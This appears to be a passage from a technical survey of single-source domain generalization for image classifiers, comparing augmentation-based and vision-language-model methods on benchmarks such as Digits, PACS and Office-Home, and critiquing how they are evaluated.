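MNIST has no dates, places or group labels, but people know that a 7 stays a 7 when its colour changes. Designers can build such knowledge into the training data by altering the colour, texture or geometry of source images in ways they choose beforehand. The survey *Domain Generalization Through Data Augmentation* calls these methods rule-based, as opposed to gradient-based methods such as GUD and M-ADA.

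### Searching for harmful combinations

*Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (Volpi and Murino, 2019) falls between the two families. Volpi and Murino had both worked on GUD, but their new method uses only ordinary image-editing operations: changes to contrast, brightness, sharpness, saturation or a single colour channel, conversion to grey, and solarisation, which inverts the pixels above a brightness threshold. Counting each strength separately, there are 211 options. A tuple applies three of them in a row, so there are $211^3$, or about 9.4 million, possible tuples.

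The search looks for the tuple $T$ that lowers the accuracy of a trained model $M$ the most:

$$\min_{T}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{M(T(x_i))=y_i\}$$

The search applies the same tuple to all $n$ images, so it finds a harmful domain rather than a separate change for each image. In DRO terms, the uncertainty set contains 9.4 million altered copies of the source. The search needs only the model's predictions, not its gradients.

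Volpi and Murino tried two ways of searching. Random search tests tuples at random and keeps the worst. Evolutionary search starts with ten random tuples and repeats three steps:

1. Select tuples from the current set, favouring those with low accuracy.
2. Swap operations between pairs of selected tuples.
3. Replace each operation with a random one with probability 0.1.

A network's accuracy fell from 99.3% on unaltered MNIST images to 16.0% on the worst of 10,000 random tuples of transformations. The lowest accuracy found by evolutionary search, across six runs of 1,000 trials each, was 12.2%. Training with GUD helped little, giving 17.7% in the same test.

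Training starts with unaltered images. After every 10,000 updates, the procedure searches for a tuple that makes the current model perform poorly and adds it to a list, from which later updates draw at random. After 100 searches, the list contains 100 such tuples and the option of no change. Like GUD, the method uses the model's weaknesses to choose what to train on. But it has no feature-space penalty, so Volpi and Murino rely entirely on their choice of operations to keep the digits recognisable.

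They trained a small convolutional network on the full MNIST training set and ran GUD in the same set-up. The scores are averages over six runs (accuracy in %):

| Method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 36.5 | 59.0 | 47.7 | 81.2 | 56.1 |
| GUD | 39.1 | 59.5 | 48.2 | 81.9 | 57.2 |
| Random tuples, no search | 39.5 | 75.1 | 60.3 | 83.2 | 64.5 |
| Tuples from random search | 47.4 | 81.5 | 62.0 | 83.1 | 68.5 |
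| Tuples from evolutionary search | 48.9 | 81.6 | 62.2 | 84.0 | 69.2 |

Random tuples raise ERM's average by 8.4 points, and the evolutionary search adds another 4.7, while GUD raises it by only 1.1. The kind of change made to the images therefore matters more here than searching for the worst change. The search still helps because the ERM network already classifies images correctly under many of the 9.4 million tuples, so many randomly augmented images are easy for it. Most of the gain from the search is on SVHN and MNIST-M.

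The methods ranked in the same order for a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL, another collection of photographs. ERM scored 46.6%, random tuples 50.3% and evolutionary search 53.4%.

### Random convolutions

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, transform training images with randomly weighted convolutional filters. A convolutional filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Xu and colleagues draw new random weights throughout training and train the classifier on the filtered images with their original labels. Their method uses neither the list of operations nor the search.

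For example, take a row of nine pixels in which a white stroke (1) crosses a black background (0):

$$0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0$$

Suppose the random weights are 0.5 for the left neighbour, −1 for the pixel itself and 0.2 for the right neighbour. The first stroke pixel has a black pixel on its left and a white one on its right, so its new value is $0.5\cdot0-1\cdot1+0.2\cdot1=-0.8$. The whole row becomes

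$$0,\ 0,\ 0.2,\ -0.8,\ -0.3,\ -0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0$$

The stroke is in the same place, but it is now darker than the background and has a bright rim. A second draw of 0.3, 0.6 and −0.1 gives

$$0,\ 0,\ -0.1,\ 0.5,\ 0.8,\ 0.9,\ 0.3,\ 0,\ 0$$

which is a bright stroke with a blurred right edge. The label is the same both times, so the classifier can't rely on the brightness of the stroke or the look of its edges, but it can rely on where the stroke is.

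The filters are squares 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide, and each output colour mixes all three input colours. A filter one pixel wide only recolours the image. Wider filters also change texture and blur any shape smaller than the filter, such as the hole in a small 8.

The argument that larger shapes survive depends on the filter being linear. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are two image patches and $U$ is the matrix of filter weights, the outputs differ by $U(p_1-p_2)$. Similar patches therefore tend to give similar outputs, and a uniform region stays uniform. Xu and colleagues also prove limits on how much a random filter can stretch or shrink the distances between patches, but these limits are loose: in their example with 1,000 patches, they allow distances to change by a factor between 0.01 and 5.8. On real images from PACS, the measured factor was between 0.56 and 2.87 for 80% of the pairs.

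Some random draws of the filter weights erase part of a shape. With weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.5, which sum to zero, the middle of the stroke gets the same value as the background and only its outline remains. One variant of the method reduces this damage by blending the filtered image with the original in random proportions. Xu and colleagues also filter each image in three different ways and add a consistency loss that penalises differences between the three predictions.

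A small network trained on 10,000 MNIST images averaged 53.50% accuracy over the four target digit datasets with ERM and 72.88% with random convolutions. Filters one pixel wide, which only recolour the image, reached 70.63% without the consistency loss, so most of the gain comes from recolouring. Random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation reached only 56.98%.

The same comparison includes GUD and M-ADA, but their scores match the published ones exactly, so Xu and colleagues probably copied them. It is fairer to compare each method's gain over its own ERM baseline, which is 19.4 points for random convolutions and 10.2 for M-ADA. This comparison still favours random convolutions, because Xu and colleagues chose the filter sizes and the weight of the consistency loss using accuracy on the four targets.

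Random convolutions also help when the source domain is much larger. An 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) trained on ImageNet photographs classified 20.23% of a set of sketches correctly with ordinary training and 30.70% with random convolutions. But the method can lower accuracy on the source domain. On ordinary photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 88.15% to 83.72% with filtered images and to 72.7% with the blended variant. Xu and colleagues warn that training a model to ignore texture may do harm when categories are similar, because texture helps tell them apart.

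### Repeating a small filter

Wide filters distort the image more but also destroy more of its content. *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (Choi, Das and colleagues, 2023) instead applies a filter three pixels wide between one and ten times, using the same random weights each time.

Applying the first filter from the example twice is the same as applying one five-pixel filter with weights 0.25, −1, 1.2, −0.4 and 0.04. The outermost weights are small compared with the middle one. In a five-pixel filter drawn directly, the outer weights would on average be as large as the middle one, so distant pixels would have more influence. Ten repetitions cover 21 pixels, but the nearest ones still tend to have the most influence.

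Repeated convolution is equivalent to a single linear filter, so a wide filter could produce any image that repetition alone produces. Repetition only makes the less destructive wide filters more likely. Choi and colleagues tested this explanation by reducing the outer weights of ordinary wide filters, and accuracy then fell less as the filters grew.

In each repetition, the full method also reduces the outer weights of the small filter by a random amount, resets the contrast and brightness of the result to random values, and applies each weight to a slightly displaced pixel. The displacements vary smoothly across the image, so they bend the strokes of a digit as a different font or handwriting would.

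Choi and colleagues reran random convolutions in their own set-up, with a small network (LeNet) and 10,000 MNIST images (accuracy in %):

| Method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.52 | 54.92 | 42.34 | 78.21 | 52.00 |
| One random filter | 61.66 | 84.53 | 67.87 | 85.31 | 74.84 |
| Repeated, new weights each time | 60.73 | 78.47 | 71.46 | 88.20 | 74.72 |
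| Repeated, same weights | 65.67 | 76.26 | 77.13 | 93.98 | 78.26 |
| Full method | 69.67 | 82.30 | 79.77 | 93.67 | 81.35 |

Repeating the filter helps only when its weights stay the same. Repetition raises accuracy on the three targets whose digits differ in shape from MNIST's, including USPS, where GUD gained little or nothing. On MNIST-M, whose digits have the same shapes as MNIST's, accuracy is lower than with one filter. The displacements and contrast changes help on digits only when combined with smaller outer weights. Without smaller outer weights, adding both to the repeated filter lowered average accuracy from 78.26% to 77.08%.

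The improvement is much smaller on PACS. A ResNet-18 averaged 63.15% over the four possible sources with ERM, 67.50% with one random filter and 68.88% with the full method. With the larger ResNet-50, the full method beat a single filter by 0.93 points. The table also lists GUD at 58.70%, which is below ERM. GUD beat its own ERM baseline on PACS in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, so this score probably comes from a different set-up and is weak evidence of how the two methods compare.

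Geometric changes cause problems when every pixel has a label. Choi and colleagues trained a segmentation network on street scenes from Grand Theft Auto V and tested it on four other street-scene datasets. Average mIoU was 29.91% for ERM, 30.80% for one random filter, 36.19% for the full method and 36.64% for the full method without displacements. The displacements move the edge of a car in the image without moving its labels.

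### Corruptions and attention

In *Attention Consistency on Visual Corruptions for Single-Source Domain Generalization*, Cugu, Mancini and colleagues (2022) return to a fixed list of transformations, made up of all 19 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions and three based on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The first of these three gives all the waves the same strength, which removes most colour and texture. The second removes the slowly varying waves and leaves mainly edges. The third distorts the positions of the waves.

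ACVC trains on each image together with a randomly corrupted copy. Fog or noise doesn't move a dog within the image, so the network should base its decision on the same part of both images. Cugu and colleagues measure this with class activation maps. In their network, the score for "dog" is an average of the scores at each location, and the map shows how much each location contributes. ACVC rescales each map to sum to 1 and penalises the difference between the two images' maps.

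Suppose an image has four regions. On the clean photograph, the "dog" map gives 0.7 to the region with the dog's head and 0.1 to each of the others. On the foggy copy, it gives 0.7 to a region of grass and 0.1 to each of the others. The penalty (the Jensen-Shannon divergence) is 0.25, even if the network predicts "dog" both times. It would be zero if the maps were identical. A second penalty discourages the maps of the three most probable wrong classes from concentrating on any one place.

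Cugu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, already trained on ImageNet, on the photographs in PACS. They did not run GUD or M-ADA, but they did run ME-ADA, the extension of GUD that rewards uncertain predictions (accuracy in %):

| Method | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.62 | 18.56 | 25.81 | 33.33 |
| ME-ADA | 55.61 | 28.92 | 24.63 | 36.39 |
| RandAugment | 67.81 | 28.94 | 36.96 | 44.57 |
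| Corruptions alone | 67.23 | 30.26 | 43.81 | 47.10 |
| ACVC | 67.80 | 30.31 | 46.42 | 48.18 |

RandAugment, which picks standard transformations at random, beats ME-ADA by 8.2 points. ACVC's corruptions account for 13.8 points of its 14.9-point gain over ERM. Its attention penalties add the other 1.1 points, which could be chance because the standard deviation of ACVC's average is 2.8 points. Each penalty used alone lowered accuracy.

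The evidence for the attention penalties is stronger on a larger source of 7,783 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Average accuracy over six other styles was 58.61% with corruptions alone and 60.01% with ACVC, with standard deviations below one point. ME-ADA scored 51.67%, slightly less than ERM's 52.44%. When Cugu and colleagues replaced the clean image's attention map with the object's true outline, accuracy was 58.65%, so showing the network where the object was helped less than training it to keep its attention consistent.

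These scores are not comparable with those of Choi and colleagues. Their ERM baseline, also a ResNet-18 trained on PACS photographs, averaged 56.31% over the other three styles, higher than every average in the PACS table above. Cugu and colleagues trained their ERM network without augmentation, which may explain part of the gap.

### What the designer knows about the targets

One objection to all these methods is that the choice of transformations uses knowledge of the targets. Someone who knows that the tests include coloured digits and sketches can choose transformations that produce coloured digits and outlines. The benchmark then measures how closely the transformed training images resemble the test images, and a good score is weak evidence of performance on other targets.

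The gains follow this pattern. Random filters one pixel wide, which only recolour the image, raised accuracy by 26.3 points on MNIST-M and by 1.0 on USPS, where the digits are as grey as MNIST's. In *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024) trained AlexNet on PACS photographs together with their thin edge maps. Accuracy rose by 28.2 points on sketches, 10.9 on cartoons and 4.2 on art paintings. ACVC's edge filter makes similar images, and adding the three Fourier corruptions to the other 19 raised ACVC's average accuracy on PACS from 42.12% to 47.10%.

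Sometimes the training and test transformations are nearly the same. Volpi and Murino report that training on transformed digits raised accuracy on negative images from 43.6% to 99%, but solarisation, one of their transformations, similarly turns bright pixels dark. Cugu and colleagues avoid direct overlap by testing on other styles rather than on corruptions. CIFAR-10-C would not be a fair test of a model trained on all 19 corruptions, because it uses the same ones.

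Efthymiadis and colleagues scored models on transformed source images to examine the effect of overlap between training and test transformations. The scores overstated accuracy on the real targets for models trained on the same transformations. They also overstated ACVC's accuracy, probably because some of its corruptions were among the test transformations. The remedy is to hold some transformations out of training and use them for validation.

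Defenders of hand-designed transformations can reply that every method needs some assumption about the targets, as the example of the two tomato farms showed. Efthymiadis and colleagues point out that a tacit assumption of the task is that people can recognise the targets. Knowing which changes leave an object recognisable is then a legitimate starting point. Gradient-based methods also suit some targets better than others. M-ADA, for example, gained most on noise, which its scattered pixel changes probably resemble, and lost accuracy on contrast. With an explicit list of transformations, other people can at least inspect the assumption.

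This is a good reply to the objection that hand-designed transformations are uniquely unfair, but it doesn't make the benchmark scores more informative. How informative they are depends on whether the designer would have chosen the same transformations without knowing the target domains. This is hard to establish for Digits and PACS because both benchmarks were public before most of these methods existed.

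The assumption can also be wrong. On the farm where every ripe tomato is large and red, random recolouring makes colour useless and leaves size as the only clue. The classifier would then call every large green tomato ripe, which is right for the variety that stays green when ripe but wrong for the ordinary one. Cugu and colleagues also caution that their corruptions may not suit a source domain such as sketches, which contain little information to remove.

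Image transformations give smaller gains on natural shifts, such as a change of surroundings, than on edited images or changes of artistic style. NICO++ contains photographs of objects in different settings, such as grass, water or dim light. When Efthymiadis and colleagues trained on one setting at a time and tested on the others, combining their edge maps with 76 library transformations raised accuracy from 23.8% to 27.3%. On PACS, the same combination raised AlexNet's accuracy from 43.46% to 60.97%.

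Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset with tissue images from five hospitals, is closer to the medical uses that motivate much of this research. With three hospitals pooled for training and two for testing, ERM scored 86.42% and random convolutions 87.70%. AugMix, which blends several standard transformations of an image, scored 85.39%, so generic transformations can also lower accuracy. The edge maps and library transformations reached 94.37%, with most of the gain at one of the two test hospitals, where accuracy rose from 82.26% to 95.86%.

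## Using pretrained vision-language models with one source domain

Hand-designed transformations add a designer's knowledge of images to the training data. A pretrained vision-language model adds knowledge through its starting weights, which were learned from very large numbers of captioned images, including photographs, drawings, paintings and cartoons. The labelled examples still come from one source domain.

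The best-known of these models is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder and text encoder turn images and phrases into vectors in one shared space. Training pulls each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify an image $x$, the user writes a phrase $t_k$ for every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and computes

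$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(u(x)\cdot v(t_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(u(x)\cdot v(t_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where $u(x)$ and $v(t_k)$ are the image and text vectors, scaled to length 1, and a small temperature $\tau$ exaggerates the differences. If the similarities to "dog", "horse" and "elephant" are 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20, then at $\tau=0.01$ the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%.

This classifier needs no source images at all, which makes it an awkward rival for methods that learn from a source domain. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLMs for Domain Generalization*, list its accuracy next to that of methods trained on three domains and tested on the fourth (in %):

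| Model | Benchmark domains used in training | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ResNet-50 score on each dataset | Three | 90.0 | 79.9 | 71.8 | 55.4 |
| CLIP | None | 96.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 33.4 |
| CLIP with learned prompts (CoOp) | Three | 96.2 | 77.6 | 83.9 | 48.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | None | 96.3 | 85.7 | 85.1 | 46.8 |

CoOp keeps both of CLIP's encoders frozen and learns vectors that replace the words around the class name. InternVL3-8B is a multimodal language model that takes images and text as input and outputs text.

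An untuned model's average over the four domains is also its single-source score, since each domain serves as a target equally often. CLIP's 96.2% on PACS can therefore be compared with the single-source results, and it is far higher than all of them. But on Terra, which contains wildlife pictures from fixed cameras, CLIP scores 22 points below the best ResNet-50 method. Learned prompts add 15.4 points on Terra but give no improvement on PACS.

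### Style words in place of image changes

Most single-source work with these models keeps a small ResNet as the classifier and uses the large model to enrich the classifier's training data. *ProMEA* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this with text. It uses a language model to generate substitutes for the source's style word, which gives prompts such as "a sketch of a dog" or "a painting of a dog". Each prompt also contains learnable vectors, trained to make the new style prompts differ from the source prompt.

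CLIP's text encoder turns the prompts into features, and a Fourier transform splits the features into amplitudes (the strength of each wave) and phases (its position). In a picture, mostly the amplitudes carry style and the phases carry the arrangement of objects. ProMEA combines the amplitudes from a prompt with the phases from a source image's features, and trains the classifier on the result with the image's original label. At test time, it can also replace a target image's amplitudes with a weighted mixture of the prompts' amplitudes, without updating any weights.

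The split is harder to justify for text than for images. Neighbouring pixels are related, so a wave across an image is meaningful, but the numbers in a text vector have no natural order. Shuffling them would change the amplitudes without changing the vector's meaning.

ProMEA trains the ResNet and the learnable prompt vectors, and Wang and colleagues describe no further training of the CLIP encoder. In their ablation on PACS, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 without ProMEA's additional losses scored about 66%, training on the combined features raised this to 69.1%, and the full method reached 71.9%. The comparison with ERM on PACS is less clear, because the table lists ERM's average as 40.70% but ERM's four scores average 61.2%. ProMEA scored 67.50% on VLCS, compared with 59.56% for ERM, and 60.29% on Office-Home, compared with 56.00% for ERM.

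These gains are useful, but StyDeSty, an earlier style-transfer method, reached 71.35% in the same comparison, so CLIP's text encoder gives ProMEA an advantage of about half a point over StyDeSty on PACS. CLIP's performance on PACS comes mostly from matching images to text, which ProMEA's ResNet doesn't learn to do.

### Generating whole images from prompts

A text-to-image diffusion model can supply complete new training images. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a prompt. The method in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, called PAPT, freezes the diffusion model and its text encoder and learns only vectors that replace words in the prompt.

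For each class, PAPT first learns a category vector to fill the gap in "a photo of a …". It adds noise to source images of the class and adjusts the vector until the frozen model predicts that noise well. It then learns style vectors for prompts of the form "a photo of a … in the style of …", and stores each new style in a memory bank that starts with three named styles such as watercolour, oil painting and pixelated images. A classification loss keeps the generated image close to its category vector, and an adversarial loss is meant to keep it away from the styles in the bank. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet then trains on both the source and generated images.

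PAPT minimises the adversarial loss $\sum_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the computed probability that an image belongs to stored style $i$. As printed, this loss favours images that copy a stored style, because the probabilities sum to 1 and can't all be small. With two stored styles, an image equally unlike both has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and a loss of −1.39, while an image that clearly copies one has 0.99 and 0.01 and a loss of −4.62. Learned styles did raise accuracy, but perhaps not for the intended reason.

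The PACS ablation, with a ResNet-18, separates the contributions. Each column names the single training style, and the scores are averages over the other three (in %):

| Training images | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 34.00 | 58.60 | 66.40 | 27.50 | 46.60 |
| Added images from "a photo of a" and the class name | 40.23 | 59.17 | 68.80 | 66.91 | 58.78 |
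| Category vectors and named styles | 55.55 | 68.87 | 71.56 | 69.36 | 66.34 |
| One learned style as well | 58.72 | 69.00 | 75.61 | 77.55 | 70.22 |
| Full PAPT | 62.12 | 69.84 | 78.57 | 80.34 | 72.72 |

The simplest prompt, which involves no learning, accounts for 12.2 of the 26.1 points gained. Category vectors and named styles together add 7.6, and learned styles add the remaining 6.4. On VLCS, the simplest prompt accounts for 6.3 of the 11.4 points gained.

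Four fifths of the gain from the plain prompt comes from the models trained on sketches. Their targets are photographs, art paintings and cartoons, so the prompt "a photo of a dog" produces labelled images of a target domain. VLCS consists entirely of photographs, so the same prompt suits all its targets. In these cases the classifier has trained on a very good substitute for target data, although none of it came from the benchmark.

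PAPT's lead over earlier methods also depends on the results with sketches as the source. Averaged over photographs, art and cartoons as single sources, PAPT scores 70.2%, slightly below the 70.9% for Choi and colleagues' repeated random convolutions in the same comparison. With art as the source, it is seven points behind. The source-only network in PAPT's ablation is much weaker than other groups' ERM networks, so PAPT might do better in a stronger set-up. Still, a large image generator has no clear advantage over random filters on three of the four sources.

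### Generating images that the classifier gets wrong

PAPT chooses styles without regard to the classifier's weaknesses. Its successor, *PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), uses the adversarial idea behind GUD but searches among the images a diffusion model can produce. The search adjusts a small set of weights added by LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a layer's weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns an addition $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. In a 1,000 by 1,000 layer, an addition of rank 4 has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

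PAPT++ first tunes the generator to make reference images that match the class name but differ from one another. Two frozen models score these properties: HPSv2, trained on human preferences between images, and DINOv2, an image encoder. The method then alternates for eight rounds between generating 16 difficult images per class and training the classifier. In each round, it chooses the LoRA weights $\phi$ by

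$$\min_{\phi}\ L_{\text{den}}(\phi)-\lambda\,L_{\text{risk}}(\phi)$$

$L_{\text{risk}}$ is the current classifier's loss on the generated images. $L_{\text{den}}$ is the generator's error when it removes noise from the reference images, and this term penalises a generator that can no longer reproduce the appearance of the class. The classifier is again a ResNet, and the diffusion model is not used at test time.

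Xu and colleagues prove that the target loss is at most the worst-case loss over the distributions the generator is allowed to produce, plus a term for how far the target distribution lies outside that set. That term is unknown without target data, as in earlier DRO bounds.

PAPT++ raised single-source accuracy from PAPT's 72.72% to 73.43% on PACS, from 73.37% to 74.21% on VLCS and from 62.03% to 65.36% on Office-Home, where ERM scored 54.50%. On CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severity levels, ERM scored 68.90%, PAPT 74.11% and PAPT++ 82.34%.

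Classifier guidance, the new element, adds only 0.8 points on PACS, where accuracy without it is 72.67%, and 2.0 points on VLCS. It barely raised the source-trained guide classifier's loss on the images, from 0.78 to 0.79, but it raised a separate ResNet-50's loss from 6.05 to 6.70.

Xu and colleagues use CLIP to check whether the generated images still fit their labels, a check that GUD and M-ADA do not include. CLIP assigned the intended class to 87.5% of the images from the full method and 93.1% of those made without classifier guidance. When the search ran without the reference penalty, the share fell to 61.8%, yet accuracy on PACS was still 70.65%. Either many wrong labels do little harm to the classifier, or CLIP misclassifies some unusual images whose labels are correct.

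### Reasoning chains from a multimodal language model

Xu and colleagues replace the ResNet with a multimodal language model. Their method, RD-MLDG, trains the model to explain an image before naming its class. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, writes the training explanations without being given the label. Each explanation summarises the task, describes the image, reasons about the class, reviews the reasoning and states a conclusion.

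An explanation may stay the same when the picture changes. A printer in a photograph and a printer in clip art look different, but "a box with a paper tray" fits both. To test this, the group compared embeddings of wildlife images and of their explanations across camera locations. The average distance between locations was 0.239 for images and 0.099 for explanations. But the explanations follow a fixed format, which would bring their embeddings closer together even if the content varied.

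Training on the explanations alone turned out to be worse than training on labels. RD-MLDG therefore uses both. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and an explanation made of tokens $r_1,\dots,r_T$, it minimises

$$-\log p(y\mid x,q_{\text{label}})-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(r_t\mid r_1,\dots,r_{t-1},x,q_{\text{reason}})$$

where $q_{\text{label}}$ asks for the class directly and $q_{\text{reason}}$ asks for an explanation. Dividing by $T$ stops long explanations from dominating. The model next writes its own explanations for the source images, keeps those that end in the correct label, and trains on them. This happens three times. All the training goes into LoRA weights in the vision encoder and the language decoder, while the original weights stay frozen.

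On Terra, the share of explanations with a wrong conclusion fell from 39.5% to 14.8% over these rounds. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of better reasoning, but the explanations are for training images whose labels the model has been learning, and a poor argument can still end in the right label.

The single-source experiment uses Office-Home and a smaller, two-billion-parameter model, InternVL3-2B. RD-MLDG averages 89.37%, compared with 62.03% for PAPT, the best earlier method in the table. The table compares RD-MLDG only with older single-source methods and does not include an InternVL3 model trained on the same source with labels alone, so we can learn almost nothing about the effect of reasoning from the 27-point lead.

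The nearest substitute comes from the experiments with three training domains (accuracy in %):

| Model and training | Office-Home | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B, labels only | 89.16 | 66.47 |
| InternVL3-2B, RD-MLDG | 91.08 | 70.94 |
| InternVL3-8B, untuned | 85.10 | 46.84 |
| InternVL3-8B, labels only | 89.39 | 66.69 |
| InternVL3-8B, explanations only | 88.76 | 64.56 |
| InternVL3-8B, RD-MLDG | 91.73 | 70.65 |
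| GPT-4o, untuned | 90.12 | 60.49 |

The full method improves on label training by about two points on Office-Home and four on Terra, a respectable gain but much smaller than the single-source table suggests. The untuned 2B model scores only 3.41% on Office-Home because it often fails to follow the instructions, so it isn't a meaningful baseline. Untuned GPT-4o, which wrote the training explanations, scores slightly higher on Office-Home than the single-source model trained on them.

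### Describing the target in words

People deploying a model often know something about the target domain even when they have no images from it. *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari and Guo, 2025) defines a problem in which the learner receives one labelled source domain and a description of the intended target, such as "night-time driving in snow".

STAR passes the description through CLIP's frozen text encoder to obtain a vector $\phi$. For a batch of $n$ source images with features $z_i$ and mean $\mu$, it moves the centre of the batch to $\phi$ by computing $z_i-\mu+\phi$. It finds the directions in which these shifted features are largest, projects the original features onto the strongest of these directions, and trains the classifier on a blend of the projected and original features. STAR also trains its feature extractor to reproduce CLIP's image embeddings of the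 source images.

The description affects the projection in a simple way. The strongest directions are the leading eigenvectors of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\mu+\phi)(z_i-\mu+\phi)^\top=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top+n\,\phi\phi^\top$$

The cross terms cancel because the centred features sum to zero. Without the last term, these would be the main directions of variation in the source. The text therefore adds weight only to the direction $\phi$, and the rest of the projection comes from the source batch.

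Suppose two images have features $(3,1)$ and $(1,1)$ and the description gives $\phi=(0,4)$. The sum is 2 along the first axis and 32 along the second. If STAR keeps only one direction, it keeps the second, so both images become $(0,1)$ and lose the feature that distinguished them. Blending with the original features guards against this loss.

Heidari and Guo report that STAR beats existing single-source methods in image classification and object detection. However, STAR uses a description of the target domain, which those methods did not have. This relaxes the strict rule that nothing is known about the target to a rule that no target images are available. The weaker rule suits a hospital that knows which scanner it is about to buy, but not a robot whose next environment is unknown. A model prepared for snow may also need retraining for fog.

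A description such as "a variety that stays green when ripe" could in principle resolve even the tomato example, where two farms have identical photographs and opposite labels, by supplying the missing fact. STAR would have trouble using it, though, because its one added direction changes how much weight each feature gets and cannot make green mean ripe.

*ProMEA* and PAPT relax the rule less explicitly. Neither receives a description of the target, but "sketch", "painting" and "photo" are ordinary words for kinds of picture and also the names of PACS domains. Starting PAPT's memory bank with other styles hardly changed its results, which suggests that they did not depend on a lucky choice. However, each of the three sets of styles included something close to a PACS domain: oil painting in one, ink drawing in another and line art in the third.

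### Test domains in the pretraining data

If the pretraining images include the style of the test domain, a good score may reflect exposure to that style during pretraining rather than generalisation to a new one. Yu and colleagues made this objection in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024). They examined how information about the test domain can leak into an evaluation through supervised pretraining on ImageNet and through selecting models by their test-domain accuracy. They recommend training from scratch or starting from self-supervised weights, which are pretrained without human labels, and testing on several domains. They also reran existing algorithms under the changed protocol.

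Pretraining can expose a model to the test domain, and this objection already applies to the ResNets in this field that start from ImageNet weights. ImageNet contains labelled photographs of dogs, elephants and guitars, all of which are PACS classes. A network that starts from ImageNet weights, trains on PACS sketches and is tested on PACS photographs has therefore already trained on labelled photographs of some of the test classes. The Digits experiments largely avoid this problem because they train small networks on MNIST alone.

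CLIP makes the problem worse because its training captions can name a class and a style together. A caption such as "pencil sketch of an elephant" works much like a label from the target domain. Replacing supervised ImageNet weights with CLIP would defeat the purpose of the recommendation, even though nobody annotated CLIP's images for a classification task. OpenAI has not released the training images, so others cannot easily measure the overlap.

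The usual reply is that deployed systems start from pretrained weights anyway. A company building a wildlife classifier has no reason to train from scratch to satisfy a benchmark, and it benefits if pretraining has already covered its target domain. This is a sound argument about which system to build. The 2025 survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* describes the same move towards foundation models (large pretrained models that serve many tasks) and concludes that they significantly affect performance.

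Pretraining covers some domains much better than others, and it may not cover the user's domain as well as it covers the benchmark. CLIP, for example, does very well on PACS and poorly on Terra. In a test by Xu and colleagues, InternVL3-8B correctly identified 17.8% of images across 50 aircraft types. A high score on PACS is therefore weak evidence that a model will work on images from an unusual scanner or a remote camera.

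### How much the backbone contributes

The backbone accounts for most of the gain on Office-Home, where accuracy rises from 54.50% for a single-source ResNet-50 trained by ERM to 89.37% for RD-MLDG. Untuned InternVL3-8B reaches 85.10% with no source images, which covers 30.6 of the 34.9 points. This estimate is rough because the single-source RD-MLDG model uses the smaller 2B version, but the method also adds only about two points in the ablation with three training domains.

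Training helps more on Terra. Ordinary fine-tuning on labels from three camera locations improves InternVL3-8B by 19.9 points, and the reasoning method, which adds explanations, improves it by another 4.0. It is unknown how large either gain would be with a single location.

The results of PAPT and PAPT++ depend on the classifier's backbone as well as the generator. In the *PAPT++* tables, ERM on PACS scores 49.34% with a ResNet-18 and 66.90% with a ResNet-50, while PAPT++'s lead over ERM shrinks from 24.1 to 12.5 points. Part of its lead with the ResNet-18 may therefore come from a weak baseline.

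Two baselines that take little compute would make such claims much easier to judge: the pretrained model with no further training, and the same model fine-tuned on only the source labels. Methods that generate images also need a control that uses the plain prompt, which PAPT's ablation includes.

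## Choosing and comparing methods without target data

Even ERM requires choosing settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. GUD adds the penalty $\gamma$, and M-ADA adds the number of simulated domains and the weight of its reward. Researchers normally train several models and keep the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set of labelled images held back from training. With one source domain, the validation images also come from that domain, so accuracy on them measures only how well a model works on new images from the same domain.

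Suppose a researcher trains three models on photographs, with these results:

| Model | Accuracy on held-out photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.0% | 48% |
| B | 98.6% | 61% |
| C | 97.9% | 58% |

From best to worst, the models rank A, B, C on the photographs and B, C, A on the sketches. A researcher who relies on held-out photographs therefore keeps A, which does worst on the sketches, 13 points behind B. Using the sketches to choose a model would avoid this mistake, but they would then be tuning data and no longer an unseen domain. A user with no labelled sketches could not do this.

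When the task is easy, source validation may not separate the models. PACS has 1,670 photographs, and the official split reserves a tenth of them for validation. Each of those 167 images changes the score by 0.6 points, so A's lead over B would be less than one photograph. Efthymiadis and colleagues ran into this problem with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Seven variants of their method tied on the held-out photographs.

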